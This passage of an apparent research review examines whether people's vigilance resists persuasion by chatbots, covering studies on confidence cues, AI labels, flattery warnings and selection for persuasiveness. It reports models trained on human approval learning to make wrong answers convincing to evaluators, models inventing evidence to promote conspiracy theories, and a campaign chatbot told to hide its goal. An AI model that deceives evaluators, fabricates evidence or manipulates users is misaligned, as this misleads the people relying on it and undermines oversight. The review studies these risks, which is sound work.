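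In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and give a long explanation, a short one or none. People believed answers more when the model sounded more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (54 percent with long explanations, 57 percent with none). *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of a chatbot's answers and how much people's confidence changed. But its conditions changed the length by only about 21 words, while one of Steyvers's models typically wrote 115 words in a long explanation and 34 in a short one.

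When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, people were better at judging the answers. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, presumably because they knew too little to find better ones when they doubted the model. The models are now old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63 percent of the time, so people may overestimate current models less. A separate confidence indicator seems to have only a small effect. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated chatbot answers marked "high confidence" as more accurate than those marked "low confidence" by about a sixth of a standard deviation.

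### Learning from a model's mistakes

Even if a model always sounds confident, people might still become wary of it because of its past errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

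In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, they did not. This is how often they adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Model's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students trusted a model that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right every time. They had been unsure about the fifth question, so they had little reason to resist. But a third experiment used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model's record again mattered only with feedback. With feedback, the model talked 67 percent of students out of the right answer if it had been right before, and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the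 figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Students tended to trust the model from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. In a fourth experiment, they relied on models more than on human advisers (83 versus 65 percent), and a good record helped the models more than the humans.

Ordinary chatbots make fewer mistakes than the one that misled these students, so their records are harder to judge. Suppose a user thinks a model's accuracy on tax questions is equally likely to be 95 percent or 80 percent. Each correct answer she confirms multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. She should be 67 percent sure of the higher figure after four correct answers and 97 percent sure after twenty. If she finds out the truth about only one answer in five, those twenty confirmations will take a hundred questions.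 By then the developer may have replaced the model, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment.

People can quickly learn how to interpret an AI's confidence when they get feedback every time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge, 50 times each, whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was more common, using only the confidence it reported. In the group with an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. Even when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent, although 44 percent of that group never really learned the pattern. But this AI's confidence was a number that differed clearly between right and wrong answers, and a model that sounds equally sure of everything would give users no such pattern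 to learn.

People may also learn little from a single mistake by an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI recommendation that must have seemed plainly wrong to them. They gave the next recommendation less weight, but the effect was tiny and uncertain once the analysis allowed for differences between participants.

### Labels and hidden interests

A model's instructions can serve the interests of whoever wrote them. Users rarely see these instructions and are not good at guessing them. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had seen the model argue for four wrong answers thought it was about as likely to be mistaken (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9).

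Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This probably does not make people more careful. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, and another in which the label made little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the same message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. On average, reading the message raised support for the policy by 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than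 with the human one, a difference that could be chance, and almost the same amount as with no label. Older people, however, reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels in live conversations where a chatbot, acting for a campaign, tried to persuade 1,500 British adults to support a policy. The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. The label alone gave people no new information, since at least 98 percent of every group realised they had talked to an AI.

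This result supports Kubsch's view that vigilance still works when people get real information about a speaker. But the disclosure combined several facts, and people may have objected mainly to the order to hide the goal. Such disclosure also depends on the campaign being honest about its instructions.

Warnings about flattery have had less success. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but the warning did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they planned to make amends. The data do not rule out that the warning reduced how right people felt by up to a fifth of a standard deviation,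 which is larger than the minimum effect the researchers had set in advance as worth finding.

The flattering chatbot told people what they wanted to hear, while the campaign's chatbot often argued for something they opposed. If Trouche and colleagues are right about selective laziness, a warning should help less with flattery, because people seldom look for faults in a conclusion they like. But the campaign's disclosure should then have worked best on people who opposed the policy, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign of that. Perhaps the disclosure worked better than the warning because it quoted specific instructions, while the warning described only a possibility.

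### Who takes the blame?

The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if it can be sanctioned for saying false things. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) explains that they think some chatbots may qualify, because users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is and developers use people's ratings to adjust it. One objection is that a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings could also qualify, though it seems absurd to say anyone could sanction a thermometer.

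However assertion is defined, a listener needs to know whether the threat of sanctions makes false claims less likely. Fear of losing trust can stop a person from saying something she isn't sure of. Training can have a similar effect on a model only if the people who rate its answers notice its mistakes. If they reward answers that merely look right, training will produce more such answers.

The people behind a model can also take responsibility for it. According to *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a model's statements can serve as justifications only where someone takes that responsibility. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says that people can hold an agent accountable if they can ask about its actions, discuss the answers and impose sanctions, and that too much of today's AI fails this test. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes proposals to record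 who created each autonomous AI system and attach the creator's reputation to it, so that nobody can escape a bad reputation by launching a copy.

Developers already have reputations to protect, and millions of people use the same model. A fault that one user finds will probably affect others, so public tests can establish a record that no single user could. This fits Grodniewicz's point that a trusting person can be fairly safe if others are checking. But a company's reputation rests on so many answers that one false claim barely harms it, and a good average is weak evidence that a particular answer is right. Companies may also gain customers by pleasing them, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that disagreed.

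### Can an argument do without a trustworthy speaker?

The argumentative theory implies that these losses matter less when the machine gives reasons. If arguments exist to convince people who don't trust the speaker, a listener who can check the argument doesn't need to know who made it. Mercier and Sperber point out that a scoundrel's mathematical proof convinces competent listeners as well as an honest person's. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a model can defend a claim only by producing more plausible text. That text may still contain a sound argument.

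*Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) reports four experiments on how people evaluate arguments that prove their conclusions. People's confidence in their own answer did not affect how they evaluated an argument against it. Trust in the source sometimes did, although Mercier and Sperber, summarizing the research, wrote that it did not seem to. Reaction times and performance on new problems suggested that trust affected how many times people considered an argument rather than how they judged it. That distinction reconciles this result with the theory, but a listener who gives up on a sound argument too early still rejects it. *The Force of the Argument Source* (Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) found that a source's partiality does influence how people evaluate political arguments, which rarely prove their conclusions.

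Jones and colleagues' third experiment is a harder test, because some students got only a message stating the model's answer, with no argument. These students had all started with the right answer, and the model gave a wrong one. Among those who knew that the model had been wrong four times, 6 percent accepted its answer from the message alone and 21 percent after a conversation. So arguments can persuade people who have good reason to distrust the speaker, as the theory says, but here they persuaded students to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

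Students' own knowledge gave them some protection. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question students had answered confidently. When the model disagreed, it persuaded 84 percent of those who were wrong and 57 percent of those who were right. In the last conversation, about a question they were unsure of, students who were right gave in about as often as those who were wrong.

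Most everyday arguments also include facts that the listener has to take on trust, such as, in Mercier's example, the partner's report that subway line A wasn't working. If a chatbot reports something like this, the listener can look it up. But if she has to look up a dozen facts in every answer, there is little point in asking the chatbot.

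## Does vigilance withstand machine arguments optimized to persuade?

An argument is optimized to persuade if someone selected it for its effect on listeners rather than its truth, or if it comes from a model trained to persuade. Experiments on how well people judge arguments have mostly used arguments that a person wrote in a single version. A language model can write dozens of versions in minutes, and anyone who can measure or predict how listeners respond can keep the most persuasive one.

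### Twenty attempts at one filter

Suppose a listener's vigilance stops 90 percent of bad arguments. If a speaker makes 20 independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

Suppose a listener accepts 60 percent of good arguments and 10 percent of bad ones. With one attempt each, a speaker with good arguments is six times as likely to succeed as a speaker with bad ones. With 20 attempts each, most of that advantage disappears, because the speaker with good arguments is almost certain to succeed but the speaker with bad ones will also succeed 88 percent of the time.

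The calculation assumes that every bad argument has the same chance of being accepted and that the attempts are independent, but 20 rewordings of one argument would mostly succeed or fail together. It also assumes that the speaker can tell which argument worked and that the failures don't make the listener more wary. Someone who tries 20 arguments on the same friend will probably annoy him, but a company can test them on other people, or on a program that predicts people's reactions, and show each listener only the one that worked best.

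An argument selected because it fooled one listener must then fool others. If listeners make mistakes at random, it still has only a 10 percent chance with the next person, so selecting it achieves nothing. Selection helps when the same arguments fool many people. Suppose one bad argument in 20 has a flaw so subtle that it fools 80 percent of listeners, while the others fool about 6 percent, for an overall rate of about 10 percent. An argument that has fooled one listener will then fool the next 36 percent of the time, and one that has fooled two in a row will fool a third 72 percent of the time.

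The 90 percent is an invented figure, and real filters may let more through. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave each of 99 Polish students one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 had written all three, but nobody had optimized them to persuade. On a scale from 1 to 7, the accurate dialogue averaged 5.3 for credibility, one claiming that exercise "detoxifies the brain" averaged 3.7, and one claiming that muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways averaged 3.4. The students noticed that something was wrong with the false dialogues, but their ratings were not far below the midpoint. The gap between the two false dialogues could be due to chance, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of 33. Students who readily admitted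 that their own views on health might be wrong gave the false dialogues lower ratings than other students did, but rated the accurate one no lower.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) selected AI replies for persuasiveness. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With two of Meta's Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies were too similar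 for selection to make much difference.

These gains are far smaller than a jump from 10 to 88 percent. Not all the replies were bad arguments to begin with, and the reward model could only estimate which would be persuasive. But selection also lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked them to make false claims.

### Training on approval

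Something similar can happen when developers use people's ratings to make a model more helpful. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose evaluators approve 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets 65 percent approval. It could raise this to 75 percent by being right 70 percent of the time. It could also reach 75 percent by staying right half the time but making its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators approve 60 percent of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally.

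In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and one on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing each program's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

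They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with bonuses for being right. After training, the evaluators approved more answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more often correct. This is how often evaluators accepted answers that were wrong:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
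| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

With the first kind of reward, evaluators misjudged 42.9 percent of all answers before training and 58.5 percent after. They had only two options, so random guessing would have produced an error rate of about 50 percent.

The evaluators were still trying, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs tended to be harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58 percent but had an easily spotted error. On the reading questions, both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing and its arguments had fewer contradictions.

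Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

The experiment made vigilance difficult. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several thousand words long, so they could not read it all. They had ten minutes to judge a program. The models were small and are now old. The results show that training on approval can produce convincing errors without anyone intending it, but they do not show how often this happens in current chatbots.

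*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found related changes in how models write. It tracked four habits: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. After training on human feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's answers got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48 percent, and all four habits became more common in a marketplace scenario. These figures don't show how many people the answers misled.

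### Facts and figures in political arguments

The reward-model experiment was part of a larger project by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

The models moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked worse than that basic instruction. Adapting the argument to what the model knew about the participant added less than one point. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

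The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was accurate in 62 percent of its claims when told to use facts, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. That combination made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

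The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers prompted a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model producing as many facts as it can may run out of ones it can state reliably.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people. The strongest human group in the first study was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the models did. When they returned after practising against the model that had beaten them, they did only slightly better.

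The models lost this advantage when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Their replies shrank from 294 words to 55 on average, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The constrained models were as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants rated the constrained models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from them, while ratings of warmth and enjoyment fell only about half as much.

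A listener would have had to check 37 claims during a conversation of about 15 minutes, so it is unsurprising that participants judged accuracy poorly. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

### Right answers and wrong ones

Political opinions are a poor test of whether people resist falsehoods, because true facts can support either side. Quiz questions are better. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten questions while another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. These were the shares of correct answers:

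| Persuader | Arguing for right answers | Arguing for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Claude lowered accuracy by 15 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12 points when it argued for right ones. But because people already got most answers right, Claude had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. Its arguments for right answers removed about 41 percent of the errors people would have made alone, while its arguments for wrong answers overturned about 22 percent of the answers they would have got right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26 and 11 percent. By this measure, both Claude and the human persuaders were more effective when they argued for right answers, though people who know an answer may also hold it more firmly than people who are guessing.

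People also became more resistant to Claude's wrong advice as the quiz went on. The share who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed Claude's right advice hardly changed. The same happened in a second experiment with the model DeepSeek v3, but not with human persuaders. People who had stayed sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. They had apparently used their own knowledge to recognize that the model was wrong. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments mostly failed to do this without feedback.

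Jones and colleagues also compared right and wrong advice. In conversations where students got no feedback, GPT-4.5 persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. When it stated its answer without an argument, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. So students found the right answers no more believable on their own, but they found the arguments for them more convincing. The gap between right and wrong arguments was small in the first conversation and grew later, which suggests that students may also have been learning something about the model.

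Skill at arguing can largely make up for being wrong. In the last experiment, GPT-5 and human advisers argued against answers that people were, on average, about 90 percent sure of. GPT-5 persuaded 78 percent of people when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. The human advisers persuaded 65 percent when right and 33 percent when wrong, so GPT-5 was about as persuasive when wrong as they were when right.

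Models are not more persuasive than people in every setting. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), results differ widely between studies, largely because of context. Liu's and Jones's teams only instructed ordinary models to persuade and did not train them on what had worked, so their experiments may understate what optimization can do.

### Conspiracy theories

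In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, such as that NASA faked the moon landings. This was good evidence for the argumentative theory, since conspiracy theorists have a reputation for ignoring reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to theories that are still developing.

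But a model that can talk people out of a false belief might also talk them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary version of GPT-4o followed the same instructions and had similar effects. Participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

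On average, the model was no more persuasive when it argued against the false theory than when it argued for it. But large shifts in belief were more common when it argued against the theory, with 16 percent of participants moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

A later experiment gave newer models permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
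|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |

The model that lied least was the most successful at promoting conspiracy theories, though three models are too few to show that lying backfires. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite being instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

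Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy had another conversation, in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims refuted one by one. Afterward they believed the theory about six points less than they had at the start. This shows that they were still open to reasons, but outside a laboratory, people misled by a chatbot don't usually receive a list of its errors.

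### Reasons or the number of claims?

These experiments could mean that people respond to reasons, as the argumentative theory says, and that models persuade them by supplying better ones. They could also mean that people respond to the number of factual-sounding claims, whether or not those claims are true.

The best evidence that listeners simply count claims comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of models with human experts. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 percent. But someone who responds to reasons should also be more convinced by ten independent facts than by one, if she believes them all. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show whether each claim adds support, whether more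 claims make it more likely that one will appeal to the listener, or whether people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

To separate the readings, a study has to change the quality of the claims without changing their number. Costello and colleagues came close in one of their conspiracy experiments, where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Conversations still contained about 12 relevant factual claims on average, almost the same as before. Arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective, but arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points instead of about 12. Part of this drop occurred because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. Even when it followed the instructions, its effect was only 64 percent as large as before. If people had just been counting claims, the restriction should have made little difference. Jones and colleagues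 found that right answers gained from a conversation but not from a bare statement, which also suggests that people noticed the content of the arguments.

However, people who respond to reasons should care whether the reasons are true, and participants could hardly tell. Both findings make sense if people judge how well a claim would support the conclusion but usually have to take the claim itself on trust. An invented laboratory report on chemicals in aircraft trails is a strong reason to believe in a conspiracy for anyone who thinks the report is real. The reasons are weaker when the model can use only real facts, and people respond less to them. Trusting premises is riskier when the speaker can invent any number of them and has no reputation to lose.

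True premises can also mislead. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracies, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model could present suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. To catch this, a listener needs to know what is missing, and few people know that much about the subject.

Neither reading explains everything. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success, though it gives a listener no reason to accept an answer and no facts to count. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were best at resisting persuasion, which fits the view that scrutiny helps. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of words like "completely" and "totally" partly explained its success, as the confidence heuristic would suggest. But in the 2026 comparison with debaters, the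 models used such words less than people did and were still more persuasive.

### From opinions to conduct

Someone whose rating on an opinion scale shifts by ten points may not act any differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Talking to a model increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated. We may therefore learn little about what a chatbot can get people to do by measuring how far it changes their opinions.

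In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had collected for the same charity for years, raised it by 7 pence. The donations were real, but they were small and came from money participants had just received. Giving to a children's charity is also weak evidence of failed vigilance.

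People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe privately. Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, even though private belief rose by more than 20. The 9-point rise could be due to chance. Participants may have worried that sharing false claims would harm their reputations. They did not publish their posts, so the results show only what they said they would do.

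Most of the change in opinion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend 15 minutes arguing about public policy with a stranger. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a model could renew the effect in the next conversation.
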